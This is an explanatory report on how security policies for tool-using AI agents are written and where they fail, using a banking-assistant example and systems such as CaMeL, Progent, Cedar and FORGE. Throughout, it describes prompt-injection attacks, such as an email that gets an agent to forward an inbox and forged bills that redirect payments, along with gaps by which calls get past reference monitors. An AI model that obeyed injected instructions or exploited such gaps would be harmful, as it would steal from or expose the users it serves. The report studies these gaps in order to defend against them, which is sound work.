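# Who writes the security policies of AI agents, and how correct the policies are

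## What an agent security policy is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, read a file, move money or run a command. A security policy is a set of rules for which tool calls the agent may make and how data may flow between them. A program outside the model checks each call against the rules before it runs and blocks any that they forbid. The protection therefore depends on the rules someone has written rather than on the model behaving well.

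### Tool calls and prompt injection

An agent works in a loop. The user types a request, and the model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a value for each of its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, makes the next call, and repeats this until it reports that the task is finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

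*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. A user asks an agent to do whatever tasks are listed in a certain email. The agent finds the email, which lists two tasks, summarising recent mail and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent then reads the twenty latest emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger's address. The agent forwards the inbox, then posts the summary. The user gets the summary and may never notice that the inbox was forwarded.

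This attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data that the agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that *direct* prompt injection, where the user supplies the hostile instruction, is a separate problem. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) says the weakness arises because these systems join the user's trusted request and untrusted text from emails or web pages into one stream, which the model reads as a whole. Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds in an email could have protected the inbox only by also preventing the task, because the to-do list was itself an instruction in an email.

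Many developers train models to resist planted instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that persistent attackers have kept finding ways past such training. It recommends treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted program, and enforcing security from outside the model.

### The check outside the model

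A program called the reference monitor, a term from older computer security, enforces the policy. It intercepts each call the agent makes to a tool and permits or rejects it according to the policy. It only works if every call passes through it, a requirement security researchers call complete mediation. In the email example, the injected sentence still fools the model, but the policy contains no rule allowing the agent to send email, so the monitor blocks the forwarding and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

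Two such systems recur in the research. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, a model that sees no outside data turns the user's request into a small program. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against rules about those origins. Progent checks each call's tool name and arguments against a list of rules that allow or forbid calls, and a language model can write those rules from the user's request.

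Rules that only allow or forbid whole tools are too coarse for many tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence in which a model chose the tools for a task in advance and the system removed the others. In 17% of the test cases, the tools that the task needed were also enough to carry out the attack. An agent that pays a bill, for example, needs a payment tool, so the protection has to come from a rule about whom it pays and how much. Rules about tool calls also cannot stop an injection that only makes the agent write a misleading summary, because it triggers no forbidden call. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop such attacks.

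### A banking assistant and its intended policy

Take an assistant for a bank customer, with four tools. `read_file` opens a document such as a bill, `get_transactions` lists past payments, `send_money` pays at once and `schedule_payment` pays on a later date. The bank and the customer want the assistant to pay only people whom the customer has named or has paid before, and never more than 500 in one payment. This is the intended policy: what the people responsible want permitted and forbidden, whether or not anyone has written it down. As rules, it might look like this:

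```
allow read_file
allow get_transactions
allow send_money        if (user named recipient or paid them before) and amount <= 500
allow schedule_payment  if (user named recipient or paid them before) and amount <= 500
block everything else
```

The example resembles a rule in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into rules for a monitor. The rule, for a simulated bank, lets the agent pay only parties that the user named or that appear in the transaction history.

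A written policy may differ from the intended one. Shi and colleagues write *A(P)* for the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. If *I* is the set of calls that the intended policy allows, a correct policy has *A(P) = I*. An over-permissive error is a call in *A(P)* that is not in *I*, and an over-restrictive error is a call in *I* that is not in *A(P)*. A single policy can contain both kinds of error, so it makes little sense to ask only whether it is "too strict" or "too loose".

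### Three ways for the rules to be wrong

Suppose whoever writes the bank's rules caps the amount at 500 but forgets to limit the recipient. The rule is then "allow `send_money` if the amount is at most 500". An attacker hides an instruction in a bill, the agent follows it, and the monitor allows a transfer of 500 to the attacker's account. This is an over-permissive error. Even a corrected rule would now allow transfers to the attacker, because the account appears in the transaction history as one the customer has paid before.

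Shi and colleagues single out the same omission when they model a careful human reviewer, who they assume would refuse a rule that grants `send_money` without restricting the recipient. The omission can also happen without carelessness. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the request "pay the bill, like last month" and found that the model-written rules did not restrict the recipient, because the request names no account, and that injected account numbers got through.

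A policy is over-restrictive when it blocks an action that the intended policy allows. Suppose the author writes "allow `send_money` if the customer has paid this recipient before", and leaves out recipients whom the customer names. The customer then moves house and asks the assistant to send 450 to the new landlord, giving the account number. The monitor blocks the payment, although the intended policy allows it. No money is lost, but the assistant has failed at its job, and a customer who is often refused like this may look for a way to switch the monitor off.

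Some annoying refusals are correct, though. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) lists a banking task in which the user has a new landlord and a rent of 2200. The assistant in the example would be right to refuse to pay that rent, because the intended policy limits payments to 500. The people responsible might then decide that the limit was a bad idea, but they would be changing the intended policy rather than correcting an error in the written one.

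Sometimes the user's intention is unclear. If a customer says "pay the bill in this file" and the account number appears only in the file, it is debatable whether the customer has named the recipient. Under the rule that Yu and colleagues compiled, the customer has not, so their monitor refused a legitimate bill. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent that can accept the account number by endorsement, an explicit step that treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The agent let through two attacks in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked it to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the contents of the file. A rule that looks only at where the account number came from cannot distinguish the real bill from the forged one, so whoever writes it must choose between the risk of refusing real bills and the risk of paying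 forged ones.

The remaining kind of fault is a coverage gap, which is an action, argument or data flow that no written rule addresses. For example, a policy's author might write a perfect rule for `send_money` but forget that `schedule_payment` also moves money. Under default deny, which Progent uses, the monitor blocks any call that matches no rule, so every scheduled payment fails, including legitimate ones such as rent. Somebody will probably complain within days. Under default allow, the monitor lets these calls through, so an attacker can schedule a payment, and there may be no sign of the gap before the first theft.

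*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists separate tools for sending money, scheduling a transaction and updating a scheduled transaction in the simulated bank that inspired this example. A policy author who remembers the first two could easily miss the third and leave such a gap.

An agent can also cause harm when its policy has no fault. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent that Yu and colleagues tested redirected an injected payment to someone already in the account's history. Both their policy and the example's intended policy permit that.

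### Policy faults and enforcement faults

In the cases above, the monitor applies the rules faithfully, but the rules are wrong. An enforcement fault occurs when the system fails to apply a correct rule. Suppose the rule for `send_money` is exactly as intended, but the assistant can also run commands on a computer and uses one to contact the bank's server directly. The payment then never passes through the monitor. This differs from the forgotten `schedule_payment`, where the call reaches the monitor but no rule covers it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and points out that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed.

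A monitor can also check a call but make the wrong decision. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a piece of text, CaMeL's interpreter marked the resulting text as trusted. In the bank example, this flaw could let an account number from a forged bill pass for one the customer had supplied, even though the rule about recipients was correct.

The customer who has lost 500 cannot tell whether the policy or its enforcement was at fault, but fixing the policy takes a better rule, while fixing the enforcement takes better software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also attributes the two faults to different people: an administrator who configures the policy too loosely, and a developer whose bug lets a request past the monitor unchecked. Testing the monitor or proving that it works addresses only the developer's mistake, so the security these systems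 promise depends on the policy being correct.

### Attack success rate, utility and AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on agent policies comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, and contains 97 legitimate user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases, of which 144 come from the bank, which has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. In each case, the benchmark plants an injection in data that the agent will read, and ordinary code then checks the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool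 the judge.

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and researchers measure it with and without attacks.

Neither attack success rate nor utility directly measures whether a policy is correct. An over-permissive error raises the attack success rate only if an attack in the test set uses the opening, and an over-restrictive error lowers utility only if a task needs the blocked call. If no test attack schedules a payment, an author can forget to restrict `schedule_payment` and still report an attack success rate of zero. Agents also fail some tasks with no policy in place, so the relevant utility figure is the drop from the undefended agent.

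The attack success rate can be low for reasons unrelated to the policy's rules. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking cases and found that 97 of them require tool calls or file reads that would never appear in a plan made before the agent reads untrusted data. Only the other 47 test the policy of a system that plans this way, such as CaMeL. The rate also depends on the model. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, carried out the attacker's goal in about 48% of cases. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two current models with no defence resisted the benchmark's standard attack in all 20 banking cases. The sample is small and the attack is old, but a policy cannot lower a success rate that is already zero without it.

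### The possible authors

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) sorts those who write agent policies into developers, end users, administrators, security experts and language models. This report separates tool developers from agent developers, because one person may write the `send_money` tool and another may assemble the tools into an assistant. It groups security experts with administrators, because security experts mostly write rules on behalf of an organisation, as administrators do. The five possible authors are then the tool developer, the agent developer, the administrator, the user and the model.

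In the bank example, each policy writer has information that the others may lack. The tool developer knows that `schedule_payment` moves money, but does not know about the landlord. The agent developer knows the full list of tools and is well placed to notice one without a rule. The bank's administrator decides the ceiling of 500. Only the user knows that the landlord is new and genuine. A model can read the user's request and write a rule for it in seconds, but it has only the information in the request and the tool descriptions. If it also reads bills and emails for more detail, an attacker can put text in them for it to read.

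Different policy writers also tend to write different kinds of rules. A generic policy holds for every task, and an organisation, a developer or a user can set one in advance. A task-specific policy holds for a single request, such as paying a bill. Since nobody will write one by hand for every request, Progent has a model do it. Shi and colleagues argue that neither kind is enough alone, because generic rules are too broad to stop attacks and task-specific rules are too narrow for other tasks. Progent therefore applies the generic rules first, and the model's task-specific rules cannot allow anything the generic rules forbid.

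CaMeL's limitations, according to its designers, include the burden on users of specifying and maintaining security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, welcomed CaMeL but was "deeply nervous" about asking end users to think about security policies, and admitted that he has enough trouble thinking them through himself.

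## Surveys of who writes the policies

Willison's worry about end users matters only if products ask them to write policies, and many do. Wang and colleagues searched 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026, for every point where a person takes part in a security decision. In 16 of the 21 products, someone sets limits on what the agent can reach, such as folders, networks or tools. Fifteen products ask a person to approve actions while the agent works, and 14 accept written rules. None lets people label data by how much it can be trusted, although eight papers, including CaMeL's, propose this.

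Wang and colleagues list 14 ways of writing rules, but that figure is probably too high. Three of them belong to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and two to the code editor Cursor, so the list covers 11 products.

### Developers, users and models as authors

For each way of writing rules, Wang and colleagues recorded the author its designers had in mind:

| Expected author | Research papers (13) | Rule mechanisms in products (14) |
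| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer or administrator | 8 | 8 |
| Security expert | 1 | 2 |
| End user | 0 | 4 |
| Language model, with human review | 4 | 0 |

(Their text gives nine papers for developers and administrators but names only eight, and eight is the number that brings the total to 13.)

No paper relies on ordinary users to write rules, but four product mechanisms do: Claude Code's instruction file, its list of blocked commands, Cursor's rules files, and the options a user types when starting Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. Wang and colleagues argue that rules written by users end up as text that the model is only asked to obey. This is true of only two of the mechanisms, the instruction file and Cursor's rules files. Wang and colleagues themselves report that ordinary code enforces the blocked commands and the Copilot options.

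Users mostly lack a way to write detailed rules. Only three of the 14 product mechanisms can restrict the arguments of a call, and all three are for developers or administrators. Most of the others apply only to a whole tool or resource. With an option like Copilot's, the bank customer could allow or forbid `send_money`, but could not cap payments at 500 or limit who receives them. Research systems are more precise. In the survey's table, five of the 13 papers have rules about individual actions or arguments, and in three more a model writes new rules for each task.

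Wang and colleagues do not separate tool developers from agent developers. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe one system, AC4A, that relies on tool developers to supply the code that checks permissions. Their survey covers 21 proposals in which different users can have different policies. They argue that one policy for everybody will often be wrong. For example, a rule that lets the agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would be wrong for a customer of a small travel agency and for somebody who never wants the details sent.

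Twelve of the 21 proposals are meant to spare users from writing precise rules. In six, the user writes the policy in plain language. In five, a model predicts the policy from the request or other context, and in one, a model predicts it from the user's earlier decisions. Michael and Roesner left out systems whose policy is the same for all users, so their survey does not measure how common user-written policies are overall.

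### Rules in instruction files

Software developers often write rules for coding agents in a plain text file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. More than 40,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026).

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the files in 64 popular code repositories. A language model split the files into 2,116 statements and labelled each one, and people checked a sample of 100. The model classed 64% of the statements as policies, which require, forbid or attach a condition to something the agent does, while the rest describe the project.

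Zheng and colleagues then sorted the 1,361 policies by what a program outside the model would have to see in order to enforce them:

| What the program has to see | Share of policies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's reasoning or wording | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| One command, file access or network connection | 29% | Never push code directly to the main branch |
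| The order of several events, or a flow of data | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

They call the last three groups, which make up 83% of the policies, observable by the system. But their enforcement program does not read file contents, so it can handle only the last two groups, which make up 45%.

Most of the observable policies also leave out something that a monitor needs. Only 26.4% name every command and path they refer to. Another 64.2% depend on knowledge of the project. For example, a monitor cannot apply "run all the tests" unless someone specifies the command that runs them. The remaining 9.4%, such as a rule against updating the project's dependencies without approval, depend on the current task. These percentages imply that only about 80 of the 1,361 policies, or 6%, both name everything they refer to and can be enforced without reading file contents.

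Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent itself should write the precise rules, because it has already read the project and the request. But an attacker who hijacks the agent could remove the rules it wrote. ActPlane therefore also loads rules from people or other trusted sources before the agent starts, and the agent cannot weaken those rules.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, found a similarly low figure in 481 public CLAUDE.md files, mostly from small and recent projects. Yan looked only at security rules and asked whether Claude Code has a built-in control, such as a list of forbidden commands, that could enforce each one. A simple program picked out lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never", a model classified them, and two security practitioners checked a sample of 180. A built-in control could enforce the whole rule for 4.4% of the rules, or about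 16% under looser standards.

A rule against running a particular command matches a built-in control, for example, but a rule against committing passwords does not, because no built-in control reads the contents of a commit. Some teams may enforce such rules with their own scripts, which Yan did not examine. The developer who writes the file is not told which rules will be enforced. When nothing enforces a rule, the developer has written down the intended policy but given the monitor nothing to apply, which leaves a coverage gap.

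Few developers seem to add the missing rules in a form a program can read. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, or 0.5%. The share was 33% among files that configure automated jobs on GitHub, where declaring permissions is an older habit. The 0.5% figure is rough because it comes from a program that searches for patterns in text.

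### Products that translate plain language into rules

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service in which a model translates a rule described in English into candidate rules in Cedar, a policy language that AWS created. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) names security, compliance and operations teams as the policy authors, and AWS also addresses developers in its documentation. The service checks that the candidates fit the tools' definitions and uses automated reasoning to look for unsafe conditions. It attaches the findings to each candidate so that the author can compare the candidates and choose one.

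A gateway between the agent and its tools then applies the chosen rules. It denies calls by default, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that allows it. According to AWS, authors can first run a policy in a mode that logs each decision without blocking anything, so they can find overly restrictive rules before customers do. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an extension to a second language, Dogwood, for limits that apply over time, such as how often an agent may call a tool or which call must come first.

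This service casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' count of zero for model-written rules in products. AWS released it the month before their cut-off date, and it uses a model to draft the rule, which a person then approves. The researchers seem to have counted Amazon Bedrock only for the settings in its administration console.

The checks can reject a rule about an argument that does not exist. But if the bank's administrator asks for a limit of 500 and forgets to mention recipients, the result may be a valid rule that does not restrict recipients.

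Policy authors for IBM's agent CUGA write policies as short text documents, and most types of policy take effect only when a trigger matches. A trigger can be a set of keywords or a similarity in meaning between the request and a phrase the author supplies (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*). In the paper's demonstration, one policy blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. A reworded request gets past it, and the agent writes code to delete a database. A second policy, which has no trigger and requires a person's approval whenever code calls the deletion tool, then stops the code from running. An author who relied only on policies with triggers would have to guess how people will phrase their requests, and would leave a gap in coverage wherever a guess was wrong.

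### How "always allow" widens a policy

Users also write policy, without thinking of it that way, when they click "always allow" or a similar button, which many products offer when an agent asks for permission. Each click adds a standing rule. Wang and colleagues found that this was the most common way products reduce prompts. They say one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, so the button is tempting.

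Suppose the bank customer approves the payment of 450 to the new landlord and clicks "always allow". If the product saves the tool but not the recipient or the amount, the new rule is "allow `send_money`". The agent can then pay the next forged bill without asking the customer, who meant to approve only the one landlord.

Permissions like this tend to grow because users see a prompt only when a permission is too narrow. They can fix that with a click, but nothing reminds them to remove a permission that is too broad.

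Most products do little to counter this. Wang and colleagues name two that support narrowing permissions, Cursor (through its administrator settings) and the agent OpenClaw, and note that users can also edit Claude Code's settings. They found no product that shows how permissions have grown during a session. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users could change their policies later. Users can therefore often narrow permissions, but they have to remember to look for the settings. Wang and colleagues say that users rarely do. This is plausible, but they worked from public documentation and could not have observed it.

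A long record of approvals is also weak evidence of what a user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running, and time pressure and trust affected how closely they looked. Somebody might approve a command on a test machine and refuse the same command on a live one. Repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue, so Salerno and colleagues advise against treating them as a stable preference. The same caution applies to systems that predict a user's permission decisions partly from earlier ones, such as the one in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). Such a system will approve too much if the earlier approvals came from a tired user.

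### An experiment with user-written rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people do better when they set their rules in advance. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. No attacker was involved.

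The first group approved or refused every action. The second group decided only on actions that a model had flagged. The third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The rule writers blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the model. The difference between the rule writers and the group with the model was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically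 under an "allow" rule. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The broad categories explain some of this. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport that the user had asked for, and the "never" rules that people did write blocked 11 necessary actions. But no task required reading private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing necessary. Still, 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask" for it. They could not have known that no task would need private information, and may have wanted to keep the choice open.

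The experiment was a short simulation with no real money at stake, and it cannot show why the rule writers approved more. Yan also recruited extra rule writers after the random assignment, but the result was similar without them. Still, if people mostly answer "ask", a product can accept rules from its users and end up with very little policy written by them.

### Keeping policies up to date

CaMeL's designers warned that policies are a burden to maintain and that constant approval requests tire users. Willison hoped for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. Michael and Roesner point out that CaMeL's policies are currently fixed in the system's design and do not vary between users. The developer therefore has to maintain them.

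Policies need ongoing work because a correct policy can become wrong even if nobody changes it. If a bank gives its agent a tool for changing scheduled payments, the old rules do not mention it. In 11 of the 14 product mechanisms that Wang and colleagues list, the rules are fixed before the agent is deployed, so they become outdated as the agent gains tools.

Evidence is mixed on whether people maintain agent configuration files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* reports that 58% of these files had never changed after somebody added them to the repository. Two thirds of the files were less than six months old, though, so many may not have needed a change yet. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites studies of thousands of repositories in which developers updated their AGENTS.md files frequently, although a frequently updated file may still lack a rule for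 the newest tool.

### The lack of research on wrong rules

None of these surveys can measure how often the rules are wrong. Finding an error requires comparing the written policy with the intended one, and a repository or product manual usually contains only the written one. For example, the bank rule "allow `send_money` if the amount is at most 500" is faulty because it lets an attacker choose the recipient, but any of these surveys would count it among the better rules because it is detailed and enforceable.

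Research on enforcing policies has mostly ignored whether the policies themselves are correct. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every one proposing a way to enforce policies assumed that a trustworthy author had specified the policy correctly. None studied policies that were too broad by mistake, contradicted themselves, or were written in a hurry. Rashidi calls for a study of such errors and thinks they plausibly cause at least as much risk as enforcement failures, but has no measurements to support this.

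The review's literature search was not exhaustive, and its finding is narrower than it sounds. Its 39 papers include a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. An automated search could get around most of the lists, which Rashidi treats as fragile enforcement. But if a list forbids one command and omits another that does the same thing, the monitor has applied the list correctly and the mistake is in the policy.

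## What the policy languages can and cannot express

A policy can be wrong because its author made a mistake or because the language cannot express what the author means. The bank's intended policy fits in one English sentence: pay only people whom the customer has named or paid before, and never more than 500 at a time. None of the languages below can express all of it without lists, labels or facts that somebody supplies separately.

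### Conditions on a single call

A Progent rule has five parts: an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the call's arguments, a fallback for calls that the monitor blocks, and a priority. In the language that Shi and colleagues define, a condition can compare an argument with a fixed value, look for it in a list or match it against a text pattern, and authors can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". In a simplified form of this notation, the rules for `send_money` might be:

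```
allow  send_money  when { recipient in [POWER_COMPANY, LANDLORD] }
                   fallback: return "Recipient not allowed"   priority 1
forbid send_money  when { not (amount <= 500) }
                   fallback: ask the user                     priority 1
```

The names in capitals stand for account numbers. When the agent calls `send_money`, the monitor sorts the rules for that tool from highest to lowest priority, with forbid rules before allow rules at equal priority. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the call. If no rule's conditions hold, the monitor blocks the call.

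Suppose the agent tries to pay the landlord 900. Both rules match and have equal priority, so the monitor reaches the forbid rule first and asks the user. But an author who wants the rent to always go through might give the allow rule a higher priority. The monitor would then allow the 900 payment without asking the user, although each rule still looks correct on its own.

The conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so they cannot test where an argument came from. Suppose an agent is about to pay 450 to an account that the customer has never paid. The intended policy allows the payment if the customer typed the account number, and forbids it if the number came from a forged bill. The call is identical in both cases, so a fixed set of rules about arguments must allow both or block both. In the earlier notation, *A(P)* cannot equal *I*, however careful the author is.

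Progent gets around this by changing the rules during a task. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple based on the transaction history. Nobody knows the account number at the start, so the policy at first allows more than it should. After the agent calls `get_recipient`, an update restricts `send_money` to the account that tool returned. A developer can write such an update in advance, or a language model can write it while the agent works. The method depends on attackers being unable to influence `get_recipient`, which Shi and colleagues assume. It also leaves the loose rule in force until the lookup.

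Rules about tool calls cannot stop misleading summaries. They also cannot stop an attacker from persuading the agent to choose the attacker's product when several would satisfy the user.

### Labels on data

CaMeL can treat Monday's and Tuesday's payments differently because it records where each value came from. For "pay the bill in bill.txt", the planning model, which sees only the customer's request, might write this program:

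```
bill    = read_file("bill.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", bill)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", bill)
send_money(account, amount)
```

The quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. An instruction planted in a bill therefore cannot add a step to the program, but it can change the account number that the model returns. In 2023, Willison proposed separating this model from the one that can call tools, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in his design.

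CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter passes these labels on, so a value computed from untrusted data is also untrusted. Here `bill` comes from a file, so `account` and `amount` are untrusted. Each tool has a rule that checks the labels. In Willison's email example, the agent may fetch the latest email at any time but may send email only to a trusted address. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

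*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reduces the tracking to simple set operations. In its basic version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. When a program combines two values, the result gets the union of their labels, so joining a trusted greeting with label { } to untrusted text with label {U} gives a message with label {U}. An email can be sent only if the combined label of its subject and body is a subset of {S}, which means the text may be secret but no part of it may be untrusted.

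They also list label rules for the tools of AgentDojo's simulated bank. Three of them concern payments:

| Tool | What the rule requires |
| --- | --- |
| `send_money` | A trusted recipient, who must also be permitted to read the amount, subject and date |
| `update_scheduled_transaction` | A trusted recipient and a trusted amount |
| `schedule_transaction` | A trusted amount |

The last rule does not check the recipient of a scheduled payment. If a customer asks the agent to schedule a payment of 450 to the account given in a letter, the amount is trusted because the customer typed it, so the rule allows the payment to whatever account the letter contains. Garby and colleagues say they deliberately made their rules less strict than CaMeL's for a prototype, but this one leaves much the same gap as forgetting `schedule_payment` did.

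Somebody also has to decide which sources are untrusted. The same list labels the contents of files as untrusted, but not the transaction history. If strangers can send the customer a small payment with a message attached, the history contains text they wrote, and a recipient taken from that text would count as trusted.

Labels also do not stop mistakes that an agent makes on its own, with no attacker involved. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems of this type approve any action whose data is untainted. If the customer asks for a payment of 50 and the model writes 5000 into the program, the amount still counts as trusted. To enforce the bank's limit of 500, the policy therefore has to check the value as well as the label.

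Strict labels also block payments that the intended policy allows. If the agent reads the power company's account number from a bill, the number is untrusted, even if the customer has paid that company for years. Endorsement can solve this in some cases. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that sorts an incoming email into one of *n* fixed categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The program endorses the category only after checking that it is on the list, so an attacker can at most choose among the *n* categories, or log₂ *n* bits of influence.

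The bank could do the same by endorsing the account number on a bill only if it matches an account that the customer has already paid. With eight past recipients, a forged bill would have three bits of influence, enough to send money to the wrong one of the eight but not to a stranger. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, presents another label-based system, Fides. According to Garby and colleagues, Fides has an optional exception for values from small sets, which its designers left off in their own tests.

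### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar, the policy language from AWS, resembles Progent in that a rule tests one request at a time. *AutoCedar* (2026) gives its form: each rule permits or forbids an action by a principal, meaning whoever is acting, on a resource, with optional conditions after "when" or "unless". The bank's limit might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
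when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

A forbid rule in Cedar overrides every permit rule, so a policy writer cannot make the priority mistake that Progent allows. Cedar also returns the same decision for the same request, regardless of what happened before. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that auditing and automated analysis rely on this property.

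*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that developers often pair Cedar with a separate store of facts. If the bank kept each customer's past recipients there, a rule could check whether a new payment goes to one of them. But unless the store also keeps a running total, Cedar cannot limit the total of several payments, so an attacker who gets past the other rules could take 500 ten times.

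AWS's second language, Dogwood, adds conditions on what the agent has already done. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a transfer only to an account that an earlier balance lookup returned, which stops the agent from paying an account number it has made up. Another adds up the transfers of the last five minutes and blocks any transfer that would bring the total to 3000 or more, so if each transfer is 1000, the third fails. An author who meant to let the customer transfer the full 3000 would have to write "more than" where the example has "at least".

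However, a Dogwood condition can look back at most 24 hours, and only within the current session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. For a rule such as "has paid this person before" to take last month's rent into account, the agent would first have to look up the transaction history in the same session, so that the rule could refer to the result. Running totals also restart with every session. The caller chooses the session's identifier, and AWS warns that limits on these totals will not hold against a determined caller.

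Sapien, a system from Google, describes the whole task as a pattern of calls. A model writes the pattern from the user's request and the tool documentation before the agent starts. For "pay my rent, like last month", it might be:

```
get_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(in_past),
                                   amount=PREDICATE(at_most_500))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@past` saves the result of the lookup under that name. The two predicates are short Python functions that the model writes along with the pattern. One checks that the recipient appears in the saved history, and the other checks the amount. The agent can make the lookup and then one payment. The monitor blocks a payment before the lookup, a second payment, and any call to another tool.

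Sapien's language blocks unlisted tools by default, but it can leave coverage gaps within the tools it lists, because an argument that the pattern does not mention can have any value. If the model omits `recipient=...`, the monitor still enforces the right order and number of payments, but the money can go to anybody.

### Rules about what influenced a call

An order of calls does not show whether one call affected another. An agent may read a stranger's bill and then pay a landlord whose details the customer typed, and the bill may have nothing to do with the payment. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result as an event, with links to the events that may have influenced it. Authors write the rules in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from given ones:

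```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(p)    :- Payment(p), Tainted(p), not PaidBefore(p).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and the monitor denies a tainted payment to anyone the customer has not paid before. The second line defines `Tainted` in terms of itself, so taint can pass through any number of steps, such as from a bill to one agent's message, then to another agent's message, and then to a payment. Despite this recursion, evaluation always ends with a definite answer because the set of facts is finite.

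The effect of the rules depends on how finely FORGE tracks influence. FORGE treats each message from a model as depending on everything in the conversation the model was given. Once the agent has opened a bill, every later payment in that conversation is tainted. If the customer types a new landlord's account number and, in the same request, asks the agent to read a bill, the rules above block the rent payment. CaMeL's labels would show that the account number came from the customer. Palumbo and colleagues accept extra dependencies as the cautious choice, because a missing one could hide an attack.

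A missing fact can be dangerous because Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. If nobody has recorded that a file is untrusted, the `Deny` rule never fires. Under a rule such as "deny the payment unless there is an approval", however, a missing record blocks the payment. Policy writers therefore have to work out what an absent fact would do in every rule. When the rules derive neither "allow" nor "deny", the outcome depends on a default chosen by whoever deploys FORGE.

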